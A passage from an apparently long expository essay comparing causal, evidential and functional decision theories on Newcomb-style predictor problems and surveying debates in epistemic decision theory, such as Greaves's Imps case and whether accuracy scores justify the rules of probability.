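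Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes causalists as comparing Newcomb's predictor to a being that pays people to believe that the sky is green. But the predictor's payout doesn't depend on an agent's reasons for choosing. She can take one box because she is an evidentialist or because one is her lucky number, and she gets the million as long as the predictor foresees her choice.

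Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* concludes that you shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone if all you envy is her choice. If a predictor rewards people for their genes, you can reasonably envy those genes, but if it rewards them for a choice, you could have made that choice yourself. The essay quotes a passage in which Joyce defends Rachel, a two-boxer who admits wishing she were more like Irene, a one-boxer. Joyce thinks Rachel is consistent because she wishes she had Irene's options but doesn't endorse Irene's choice. So the alphabetical prize helps show that Newcomb's predictor doesn't reward a method of choosing, but it leaves open whether Rachel ever had the option of a million dollars.

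### Choosing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an option. The same function can operate in more than one place. Two calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If a predictor forecasts an agent's choice by modelling her reasoning, then her choice and the forecast both depend on the output of that reasoning. She should therefore ask what would happen if the reasoning had a different output, both in her own head and in the predictor's model.

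In the paper's notation, a causal agent who has observed x picks the option a that maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x),

and a functional agent picks the one that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here V is utility, P is the agent's credences, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. As in Sjölander's equations, "do" means setting one item to a chosen value and recalculating only what depends on it. The causal agent sets her physical act, which does not change the forecast. The functional agent sets the output of her own decision procedure, and G has arrows from that output to both her act and the forecast. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 to the functional agent and two-boxing $101,000, the same as on the evidential view.

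Unlike evidentialists, though, functional theorists smoke in the smoking lesion problem without needing the tickle defence. The lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so the agent keeps the probability of cancer fixed. Yudkowsky argues for treating the two problems differently because a causalist would sign a binding contract to take one box if she could do so before the forecast. Signing would cause the predictor to put the million in. She wouldn't sign a contract to give up smoking, since that wouldn't affect the lesion. Causalists agree about the contracts, but deny that someone who never signed one should act as if she had.

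The theories also disagree about a blackmail letter. You have heard that your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether it does will write to you only if either there are no termites and you will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and you won't pay. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites, so an evidentialist pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites and only makes you someone who gets such letters when the house is fine. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents further counterexamples to both older theories, including one in which the best action is causally dominated.

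The functional formula has a serious gap, because it can require an agent to suppose something impossible. If an agent's procedure outputs "two-box", supposing that it outputs "one-box" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that anything follows from an impossible supposition, a problem that also came up for programs that know their own code. It would then follow that if the procedure had recommended one box, the opaque box would have held a million and would also have been empty. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by assuming that the agent already has the diagram G, and they say that working out how to construct it may be the theory's largest open problem. Schwarz wonders why they don't have the agent suppose only that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible.

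### Whether the forecast depends on the choice

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. A predictor could then beat chance by finding out where you are from, without modelling your reasoning. An agent following functional decision theory would presumably treat this correlation like the one between smoking and cancer, and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. He finds the result damaging to the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski suggested to him that functional decision theorists could accept two-boxing in such cases.

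In this example, a Scot who takes both boxes will usually get $1,001,000, while an English person who does the same will usually get $1,000. They make the same choice but get different payoffs because of their nationality, so the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. The same goes for Neal's predictor, which sorted people into categories. Whether a Newcomb problem is fair therefore depends on how the predictor works, even if its accuracy and the agent's conditional credences stay the same.

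A predictor that reads the agent's policy fits the standard much better. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α).

With α at 0.9, this is 0.8p + 0.1, so the probability of a one-boxing forecast is 0.9 for someone who always takes one box and 0.1 for someone who never does. With the usual prizes, each percentage point added to p gains the agent an average of $8,000 and costs her $10. The only facts about her that affect her payoff are p and the choice she ends up making. The paper's learning agent, which knew the payoffs, consistently found the best policy.

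The predictor doesn't have to reason as the agent does. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that it is enough for the agent's decision function to be an input to the predictor's. This covers a predictor that analyses the agent's reasoning without copying it, but not one that only checks the agent's passport.

The line between the two kinds of predictor is hard to draw. Suppose some physical condition makes people take one box and also, by a separate route, puts a million in it. This is only a correlation, so a functional agent takes both boxes. Now suppose a person looks for the condition, works out that it will lead to one-boxing, and puts the money in. The functional theorist would presumably take one box. But the person might only half understand what they are doing, and MacAskill objects that at some point a tiny change in the person would reverse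 the theory's advice.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours would not. The machine computes the same function as ours if the sign means "positive" there, but a different one if the sign means "negative". A functional agent's choice could therefore depend on how we interpret the predictor's symbols.

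### Which hypothetical choices count

In some problems, an agent's payoff depends on what she would do in a situation that never arises. In one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the thousand behind if she saw both boxes full. Evidential and causal agents would take both boxes, so they nearly always find the large one empty, while functional agents would leave the thousand and so nearly always find it full.

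Demski's essay *coherent care* formally defines what such a predictor may do. A decision problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a payoff and a record of what happened. The function may depend on what the procedure would do in any number of situations, but not on the procedure's source code.

This rules out the alphabetical prize as first described, but a predictor could still predict what the agent would do in a thousand unrelated choices and pay her if she would pick the alphabetically first option every time. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by counting only her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". For the same reason, they think it would be unfair to pay people a million dollars for being disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem. But they do let the predictor consider what an agent would do if she saw a full box, even though a two-boxer never sees one, so they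 need a way to decide which situations belong to the same problem.

Demski also wants a problem to give an agent beliefs that match what happens when that agent faces it. The smoking lesion fails this condition for causal agents. If everyone followed causal decision theory, everyone would smoke, so we couldn't use smoking to tell who had the lesion. A causal agent who knows this must either reject the statistics or think they don't apply to her. A stricter version of the condition would also stop the predictor from imagining an agent who is fooled, so it could consider what she would do on seeing an apparently full box only if she knew that she might be imaginary.

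A problem can be unfair to a particular agent even when the payoff depends only on what the agent does in a single choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine copying a functional agent called Fiona and punishing anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always loses, while others may win. They think we should compare her result with how another agent does against a copy of himself. They admit they don't know how to make such substitutions in general, so they don't yet have a precise definition of a fair problem.

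### The bomb and the blackmailer

MacAskill argues that following functional decision theory can lead to terrible choices. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that you would take the right one. It would not have placed the bomb if it had predicted that you would take the left one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though you can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks that an agent who knows exactly what each option will lead to should always take the better one.

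In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski replies that we should evaluate a policy by how it does across everything that could have happened. People who would go left even on seeing a bomb almost never see one, and they save $100. Another commenter points out that the right choice depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the forecast was about what you do when there isn't one, so your choice on seeing a bomb doesn't affect the forecast, and even an agent following functional decision theory should go right. The terrible advice to go left follows only if the simulation saw a bomb too, in which case you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation.

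Demski's answer explains why someone might want this policy before the forecast. It explains less well why she should follow it once she knows she is the real person and can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks functional theorists are asking which procedure it is best to have, while causal and evidential theorists are asking which act is right. He would use causal decision theory to answer both questions. On his view, it could be rational to become someone who refuses to pay blackmailers, even though each refusal is irrational.

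Schwarz makes a similar point about a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. People already facing the demand do better if they pay, but if blackmailers can tell who would refuse, refusers do better overall because they seldom get such demands. Which policy "gets more utility" depends on whether we count the people who were never blackmailed.

One commenter objects that a functional agent will pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. We can check this with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, a demand of $1,000 and a secret that would cost $1,000,000 if exposed. If the blackmailer wrongly targets a fraction e of those who would refuse, refusing costs an average of e × $1,000,000, so a functional agent refuses only if e is below 1 in 1,000. Schwarz replies that a functional agent would still refuse a demand for $1 if the blackmailer were reliable enough.

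He objects mainly that "depends on" in the fairness criterion is ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, evidentialists will often do best in fair problems. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. The criterion favours functional agents only if "depends on" has the special sense they give it. Bales found the same difficulty in the phrase "make a difference", and adding a third kind of dependence doesn't remove it.

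Schwarz also describes a case in which functional agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends having them. A causalist in his position has no children and a better life. One commenter replies that the comparison is unfair, because the causalist chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the functional agent chooses between a bad life and none. But this description already assumes that the functional agent's choice bears on whether he was born.

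### An agent that can simulate the predictor

In most of these stories the predictor can out-think the agent, but in the agent-simulates-predictor problem the agent has far more computing power. It can run the predictor's calculation and learn the forecast before choosing. Whatever the forecast, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. A simpler agent that just took one box would have got $1 million.

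This is not fair, even though the predictor responds only to the choice it expects, because the predictor can forecast correctly only if the agent's reasoning is simple enough for it to follow. Two agents might both take one box, but only the one with simpler reasoning would get the million. If the predictor can learn from a long series of past choices, this unfairness should disappear, because the predictor will come to expect one-boxing from a habitual one-boxer, however complicated her reasoning is.

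*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version in which both sides rely on formal proofs. The agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no guarantee that the forecast is right, and one could argue that it should take both boxes. It is still worrying that the agent can prove it would get nothing by taking one box but can't prove it would get a million.

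The ability to predict can also be a handicap in bargaining. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. If a human knows that her opponent can simulate her, she writes 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1, because anything higher would get it nothing.

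It would be odd to dismiss such cases as unfair if real agents might face them. Perhaps we should judge theories on the problems that agents will actually meet, instead of looking for a class of fair problems. The ranking of theories would then depend on what the world is like. MacAskill remarks that if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would want his child to follow some other theory. He adds that no standard theory would be the best to follow, because the calculations are too hard and people need rules of thumb. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about other people. It would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar problems to be common among computer programs, which are easier to copy and predict than people.

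### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without explaining how they measure performance. Sjölander measures it from the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow a theory d, perhaps through education. The score for d is E(U(d)), the average payoff if everyone followed it.

Sjölander also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, on which each agent maximises her estimate of what she herself would get. In Sjölander's definition of causal decision theory, by contrast, she maximises her estimate of the average for the population. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking. Give each person a utility of 1 for doing what suits them and 0 otherwise. Causal agents all smoke, for an average of 0.6, while personal agents all do what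 suits them, for an average of 1. (Many causalists would say that an agent should already be using what she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have meant this all along.)

Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, and that causal decision theory scores at least as high as evidential decision theory, on two assumptions:

1. Each agent has a correct model of whatever quantity her theory tells her to maximise.
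2. A theory affects people's payoffs only through the acts it leads them to choose.

For personal decision theory, the first assumption means that everyone knows what she would get from each option. It isn't surprising that nobody can do better, and the result has little bearing on how to choose under uncertainty. The causal theory's advantage over the evidential one also nearly follows from the assumptions. If a theory affects payoffs only through acts and leads everyone to the same act, its score is the average causal value of that act, which is what causal agents maximise.

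In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption fails if the predictor can detect people's theories, for example from their body language or neural activity. Let Δ be the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone is a causalist, minus the probability if everyone is an evidentialist. Provided the predictor is accurate enough for evidentialists to take one box, causal decision theory scores higher exactly when

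Δ < small prize / large prize = 0.001.

If the forecasts would be right 90% of the time under either theory, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the evidential theory wins by $799,000. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, imposing a theory won't change the forecasts, so Δ is 0 and the causal theory wins by $1,000. Both predictors could be equally accurate about the current population.

Sjölander extends the comparison to personal decision theory by assuming that if two theories lead everyone to the same act, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either. Agents who follow personal decision theory take both boxes, so it scores the same as causal decision theory. The assumption is very close to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of fairness. But the measure doesn't determine what someone facing the boxes should do, because the policymaker acts before the forecasts and may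 be able to change them. Even a causalist policymaker should therefore teach people to take one box if Δ is large enough.

### The same credences, different choices

None of these disputes has to involve a disagreement about the facts. In *Functional Decision Theory*, an evidentialist called Eve and a causalist called Carl have the same table of probabilities for Newcomb's problem. Suppose that both have the credences from the earlier example: 0.34 in the million, 0.9 conditional on one-boxing and 0.1 conditional on two-boxing. They use these credences differently:

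| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| Carl | $340,000 | $341,000 | Both boxes |

Carl and Eve could each work out the other's figures and agree with the arithmetic. Carl accepts that one-boxers usually get rich, and Eve accepts that taking one box doesn't put money in it.

Eve and Carl will have different credences once they know what they are going to do. Eve's credence that the million is there rises to 0.9, and Carl's falls to 0.1. Both are right to revise their credences, because about 90% of people like Eve find the million and about 10% of people like Carl do. Eve wins $799,000 more than Carl on average, as they both expected, so the difference in their winnings can't by itself show that either of them has worse beliefs.

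Yudkowsky and Soares's harshest criticism of Carl also concerns how he uses his beliefs. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death is a perfect predictor and surviving is worth $1,000,000. Carl can pay $1 for a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. He believes he will certainly die if he chooses a city without the coin, and has an even chance of surviving if he lets it decide. But when he evaluates each city, he holds Death's location fixed, so he calculates that he already has about an even chance without the coin, and he refuses it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". Schwarz doesn't accept that causal decision theory goes wrong in cases like this, but if it does, Carl's mistake is to ignore something he believes.

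Fiona, the functional agent, is a less clear case. She and Carl can agree about what is in the box and how reliable the predictor is. But if the million is there, Fiona will say it would have been missing if she had taken both boxes, and Carl will say it would still have been there. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these hypotheticals as tools that agents construct from their beliefs to make decisions. Schwarz replies that parts of their paper make claims about what would happen, and that such claims can be true or false. If so, Fiona and Carl disagree about what would have happened.

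Even then, we can't tell from the money which of them is right. In a problem that is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, the predictor pays one-boxers the same whatever their reasons. A false belief can still lose an agent money by changing her choice, as when she takes both boxes because she wrongly thinks the predictor is guessing. But to reward or punish her for the belief itself, the predictor would have to respond to her credences as well as her choices.

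## Predictors that respond to what the agent believes

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves treats adopting a credence as a kind of decision and describes five cases in which facts about the world depend on someone's credences, or at least correlate with them. If a predictor paid people to believe something, they would have a practical reason to believe it, but few philosophers would say that the money made the belief rational. The people in Greaves's cases instead want accurate credences, and some of them can improve their accuracy by ignoring their evidence.

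### How to score a credence

This debate usually measures inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). If you are 80% confident that it will rain, you score 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Scores for several propositions can be added or averaged.

Suppose the chance of rain is p and your credence in rain is x. Your expected score is

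p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the rain is. It is 0.25 if the chance of rain is one half, and 0 if rain is certain or impossible. The term (x − p)² measures your error, or how far your credence is from the chance. Believing that it will rain doesn't make it rain, so you can't change the unpredictability, and you get the best expected score with a credence of p. But if your credence affects the chance, you may also be able to improve your score by making the event more predictable.

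Philosophers have used scores like this to justify the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) explains that the method applies the framework of decision theory, with credences in place of acts and accuracy in place of ordinary utility. Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, give the example of Bojan, a weather forecaster who is 40% confident that it will rain next week and 40% confident that it won't. Whether or not it rains, he misses the truth by 0.4 on one claim and 0.6 on the other, so his total score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, he would score 0.5 either way, which is more accurate. In 1998, Joyce proved that, on a range of measures, for any credences that break the rules of probability, some other credences are more accurate in every possible world.

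This is a dominance argument, and like the student's argument for not studying, it requires the states to be independent of the options. Konek and Levinstein point out that its early defenders considered only cases that meet this requirement.

### Credences that affect their own chances

In Greaves's case Promotion, Alice hopes for a promotion. Her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and Alice is no good at pretending. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x.

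A credence is self-consistent if it equals the chance that the proposition has once the agent holds that very credence. In Promotion, this requires x = 1 − x, so only 1/2 is self-consistent. In Leap, every credence is. The expected scores look like this:

| Credence | Promotion: unpredictability + error | Leap: unpredictability + error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 |
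| 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.16 + 0 = 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

In Promotion, Alice gets her best expected score with a credence of 1/2. That score is still 0.25, but it would be odd to blame her belief for it, since anyone who is 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads gets the same score. 1/2 is also the only credence she has no reason to change. If her credence is 0.2, for example, she can recognise that she has made a mistake, because her chance of promotion is then 0.8. But moving to 0.8 wouldn't fix the mistake, because it would lower her chance to 0.2.

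In Leap, Greaves describes feeling pulled in two directions. If Bob is certain that he will make it, or certain that he won't, he will be perfectly accurate, and no other credence can achieve that. But whatever credence he has, it will match his chance. With a credence of 0.5 he has the worst expected score of anyone in his position, and all of it comes from the unpredictability of the jump. He hasn't misjudged anything. (He presumably has a practical reason to prefer a credence of 1, since a credence of 0 is equally accurate but leaves him at the bottom of the chasm.)

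If the chance varies continuously with the credence, at least one credence is self-consistent. The chance can't be below the credence when the credence is 0, or above it when the credence is 1, so the two must be equal somewhere. If the chance jumps, there may be no self-consistent credence. For example, there is none for the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence". If your credence in it is below 1/2, the sentence is true, so your credence should be 1. If your credence is 1/2 or more, the sentence is false, so your credence should be 0.

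The same problem can arise without a sentence that refers to itself. Konek and Levinstein change Alice's case so that her boss definitely promotes her if her credence that she'll be promoted is below 1/2, and definitely doesn't otherwise.

### Trading one belief for ten

Greaves's hardest case is Imps. Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse nearby, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − y/2 of coming out. So if she is certain that the child is there, each has an even chance of coming out, and if she is certain that there is no child in front of her, they all come out.

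Suppose that her credences about the other ten match their chances. Her expected total score is then

(1 − y)² + 10 × (y/2) × (1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

| Credence in the child in front of her | Chance that each of the others comes out | Score for the child in front of her | Expected score for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
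| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily's beliefs are most accurate overall if she denies the presence of a child she can plainly see, because she is then completely wrong about that child but completely right about ten others. Gibbard and Harper's predictor rewards irrationality with money, but Emily's reward is accuracy, which many philosophers consider the aim of rational belief.

Greaves's other two cases replace causation with correlation. In Embezzlement, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen money. The colleague predicts Charlie's beliefs well, and the more confident he expected Charlie to be of his guilt, the more likely he was to scramble some files that Charlie has since read. If Charlie doubted the colleague's guilt, that would be evidence that the files are reliable, but it wouldn't unscramble them. In Arrogance, Dean wonders whether he has a lesion that makes people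 arrogant, and in particular more confident that they have the lesion. Half the population has it, and if someone's credence that they have it is x, the chance that they do is x.

Evidential and causal approaches to accuracy disagree about these two cases, much as the two decision theories disagree about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. If Charlie conditions on each credence, doubting the colleague's guilt can improve expected accuracy overall, provided there is enough in the files. If Charlie considers only what a credence would cause, it can't, because the colleague has already dealt with the files. Dean's expected score conditional on having a credence of x is x(1 − x), so on the evidential approach he should be certain either that he has the lesion or that he doesn't. But changing his credence won't give him a lesion or remove one. If he calculates expected scores using his present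 credence in the lesion, as a causalist would, that credence has the best expected score, whatever it is.

In Imps, the two approaches agree, because Emily's credence is both evidence about what the ten children will do and a cause of it. Joyce and Weatherson note that it is the only one of the five cases that is a problem for every version of the accuracy-seeking view that Greaves considers. Greaves sees a mismatch between pursuing accuracy and believing rationally. If believing rationally just meant doing whatever leads to the most accurate credences, Emily should deny that the child is there, but that seems clearly irrational.

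The score is also a poor measure of the error in Emily's beliefs. If she believes her eyes, she has no error at all, and her 2.5 comes entirely from the unpredictability of the other children. If she denies that the child is there, her score of 1 is all error. So she gets the lower score for a belief that she has every reason to reject.

### Counting every proposition

Joyce and Weatherson want to keep the idea that more accurate beliefs are better, and argue that Greaves has left out most of Emily's beliefs. Anyone who has credences about eleven children also has credences about combinations of claims about them. One such combination is the claim that the child in front of Emily is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes her eyes, the chance that this claim is true is 0.5, and so is her credence in it. If she denies that the child is there, the claim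 is certain to be true and she is certain that it is false. The denial makes her credences in some other combinations more accurate, such as the claim that the first two summerhouse children will both come out.

There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which children are outside, and we can combine them into an enormous number of propositions. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, for coherent credences, the average score over all these propositions is a quarter of the total score over the complete descriptions. If Emily believes what she sees, her average is just under 0.25. If she denies that the child is there, she is certain of a false complete description. She is then right about half of all the propositions and completely wrong about the other half, so her average is 0.5, the worst possible for coherent credences.

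They have a more ordinary reason for scoring combinations. Suppose Bojan is certain that it won't rain on any day next week. His colleague Ankita is sure that there will be one storm, with a 75% chance of it coming on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday. It comes on Thursday. If we score only the daily forecasts, Bojan gets a total penalty of 1 and Ankita gets 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125. Bojan gets the better score, even though Ankita was right that there would be a storm.

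This is a good reply to Greaves's comparison between credences of 1 and 0, but Emily also has the option of giving in partway. If her credence that the child is there is y, her expected total over the complete descriptions is

1 − (4y − 2y² − 1) × Q, where Q = ((1 − y/2)² + (y/2)²)¹⁰.

Here Q is the probability that the ten children would do exactly the same thing on two independent occasions. Dividing the total by four gives the average over all propositions:

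| Credence in the child in front of her | Average over the original eleven propositions | Average over all propositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.2498 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.2489 |
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

Emily does very slightly better with a credence of 0.5 than if she believes what she sees, even when we count everything. But she has no more reason to be 50% confident that the child is there than to deny it. Joyce and Weatherson say that their result covers only people who become certain of a complete description that is false. They suspect that believers can often become more accurate by going against their evidence in other ways.

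Selim Berker would reject these trade-offs. He holds that whether you should believe something doesn't depend on whether believing it would help you have true beliefs about other things. Joyce and Weatherson disagree. The argument that Bojan should have a credence of 0.5 in both rain and no rain also involves a trade-off, because one of his two credences will become less accurate. If we can't add up scores for different propositions, that argument fails too.

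### Judging beliefs by their fit

Konek and Levinstein accept that denying the child's existence would make Emily more accurate, but they don't think this makes the denial rational. They distinguish the act of adopting a credence, which we judge by what it brings about, from the state of having it, which we judge by how well it fits the world.

They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record. It can influence the world, but that isn't what makes it a good belief.

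This difference leads to different formulas. Let I(q, w) be the inaccuracy of credences q in a possible world w, and let C(w‖adopting q) be the agent's credence in w imaged on her adopting q. The expected inaccuracy of the act and the state are then:

- Adopting q: Σ C(w‖adopting q) × I(q, w)
- Having q: Σ C(w) × I(q, w)

The formula for the act of adopting credences q is causal decision theory for an agent who cares only about accuracy. The formula for the state of having q uses her unconditional credences, as Savage's does, even though the world may depend on which credences she has. Konek and Levinstein don't regard this as a mistake, because a formula that supposed she adopts q would rate q higher for changing the world to match it. On their view, an agent is irrational if she prefers some other state to her own or should prefer it given her evidence.

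| Case | Most accurate credences to adopt | Credences that are rational to have |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Imps | 0 that the child is there | 1 that the child is there |

In these cases, the rational credences are exactly those with no error. Unpredictability doesn't count against a belief.

The formula for the state doesn't give the right answer in Imps by itself. Suppose Emily has already persuaded herself that there is no child in front of her. If she uses her new credences to calculate expected accuracy, those same credences come out best, as coherent credences always do on the Brier score. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule that if she knows the chances and her credences don't match them, she should use the chances to estimate accuracy. Her evidence still makes it certain that the child is there, so she should prefer a credence of 1. Much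 of the case against her depends on this rule, and they admit that it isn't fully general, since someone could also bribe her to have false beliefs about the chances.

Their strongest argument is that almost any act can affect how accurate your beliefs are. Reading your sister's diary might make them more accurate, and so might building a particle accelerator. Nobody thinks your beliefs are irrational because you left the diary alone. If those acts have no bearing on whether your beliefs are rational, it is hard to see why the act of adopting a belief should.

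A critic might reply that this abandons the idea that rational beliefs are a good means to accuracy, since Emily knows that she could have been more accurate. Konek and Levinstein compare her to someone choosing a birthday present for a partner. Buying the partner socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks would ensure that she gets what she wants. This might work better than paying attention to what she likes, but it changes her desires to fit the gift instead of fitting the gift to her desires. In their view, rational beliefs are a good means to accuracy only when the accuracy comes from fitting beliefs to the world.

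### Evidence and self-fulfilling beliefs

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees that we shouldn't judge credences by their effects, but thinks this view has more serious drawbacks. Her main example is much like Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do one. Your earlier credence in doing the handstand, conditional on this information, was 0.5, so conditionalization requires a credence of 0.5 now. But if you want to be as accurate as possible, both evidential and causal reasoning favour a credence of 0 or 1.

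Carr gives three reasons to think that your evidence allows an intermediate credence. You might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you are the kind of person who will be unsure in this situation. The teacher's information also favours neither success nor failure, so a credence of 0.5 seems a natural response. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you will fail, but no credence in between.

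If she is right, a bad score doesn't show that a belief is badly supported. Konek and Levinstein's view has the same result here, since it allows a credence of 0.5. But it also allows a credence of 0.9, which conditionalization doesn't. Carr notes the same shortcoming in a proposal to score credences by their distance from the chance rather than from the truth.

Carr also has an example that makes self-consistency look less important. Suppose you learn that the chance of some event will be 0.5 higher or 0.5 lower than your credence in it, unless your credence is 0.79, in which case the chance will be 0.79. Only 0.79 is self-consistent, and it seems to be the only rational credence by Konek and Levinstein's standard. Carr doesn't think that your evidence supports the event to degree 0.79. If she is right, 1/2 may seem right in Promotion partly because Alice's information is symmetrical between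 her getting the promotion and not getting it, and not just because 1/2 is self-consistent.

The drawback of Carr's view is that it leaves unclear what the unconditional formula measures. Suppose that before you update, you are 50% confident that you will do the handstand. The formula then gives a credence of 1 an expected score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But you know that if you had a credence of 1, you would do the handstand and score 0. The formula gives 0.5 because it includes worlds in which you fail, although nobody in those worlds has a credence of 1. Carr concludes that the formula evaluates credences as mathematical objects and not as anyone's beliefs.

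Another of her examples involves beliefs about your own credences. Suppose you are 50% confident that your credence in rain tomorrow morning will be 0.7. If it is 0.7 and you are certain that it is, you can't be wrong about it. But by the unconditional formula, certainty has an expected score of 0.5 today, while 50% confidence has one of 0.25, and lower scores are better. So the formula favours being unsure of your credence, even though you could have been right about it without giving anything up.

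Carr would still keep conditionalization and the rules of probability, but she gives up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. She thinks defenders of the unconditional formula must give us another reason to care about it. Konek and Levinstein's comparison with the birthday present is one attempt to do so. It explains why we might not want credit for making our beliefs come true, but it doesn't fully explain why we should care how accurate our beliefs would be in worlds where we don't have them.

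### When incoherent credences score better

The sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" seems to threaten the rules of probability themselves. These rules require your credences in the sentence and its negation to add up to 1. In 2013, Michael Caie argued that you can do better by breaking them. The table shows the total scores for four pairs of credences:

| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | The sentence is | Total score |
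|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | True | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | False | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

If your credences are coherent and your credence in the sentence is x, you score 2(1 − x)² when x is below 1/2 and 2x² otherwise. The lowest score you can get with coherent credences is 0.5, when x is 1/2. But a credence of 1/2 makes the sentence false, so if you keep that credence and are also certain of the sentence's negation, you score only 0.25. These two credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. Caie concluded that incoherent credences are sometimes rational.

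Joyce's theorem still holds, but it no longer gives you a reason to change. It implies that some coherent pair is more accurate than 0.5 and 1 whether the sentence is true or false. One such pair is 0.25 and 0.75:

| | Score if the sentence is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The coherent pair is better in both columns. But if you switched to it, your credence in the sentence would be below 1/2, so the sentence would become true and your score would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Comparing the pairs column by column ignores this effect, which is the same mistake the student made when deciding not to study.

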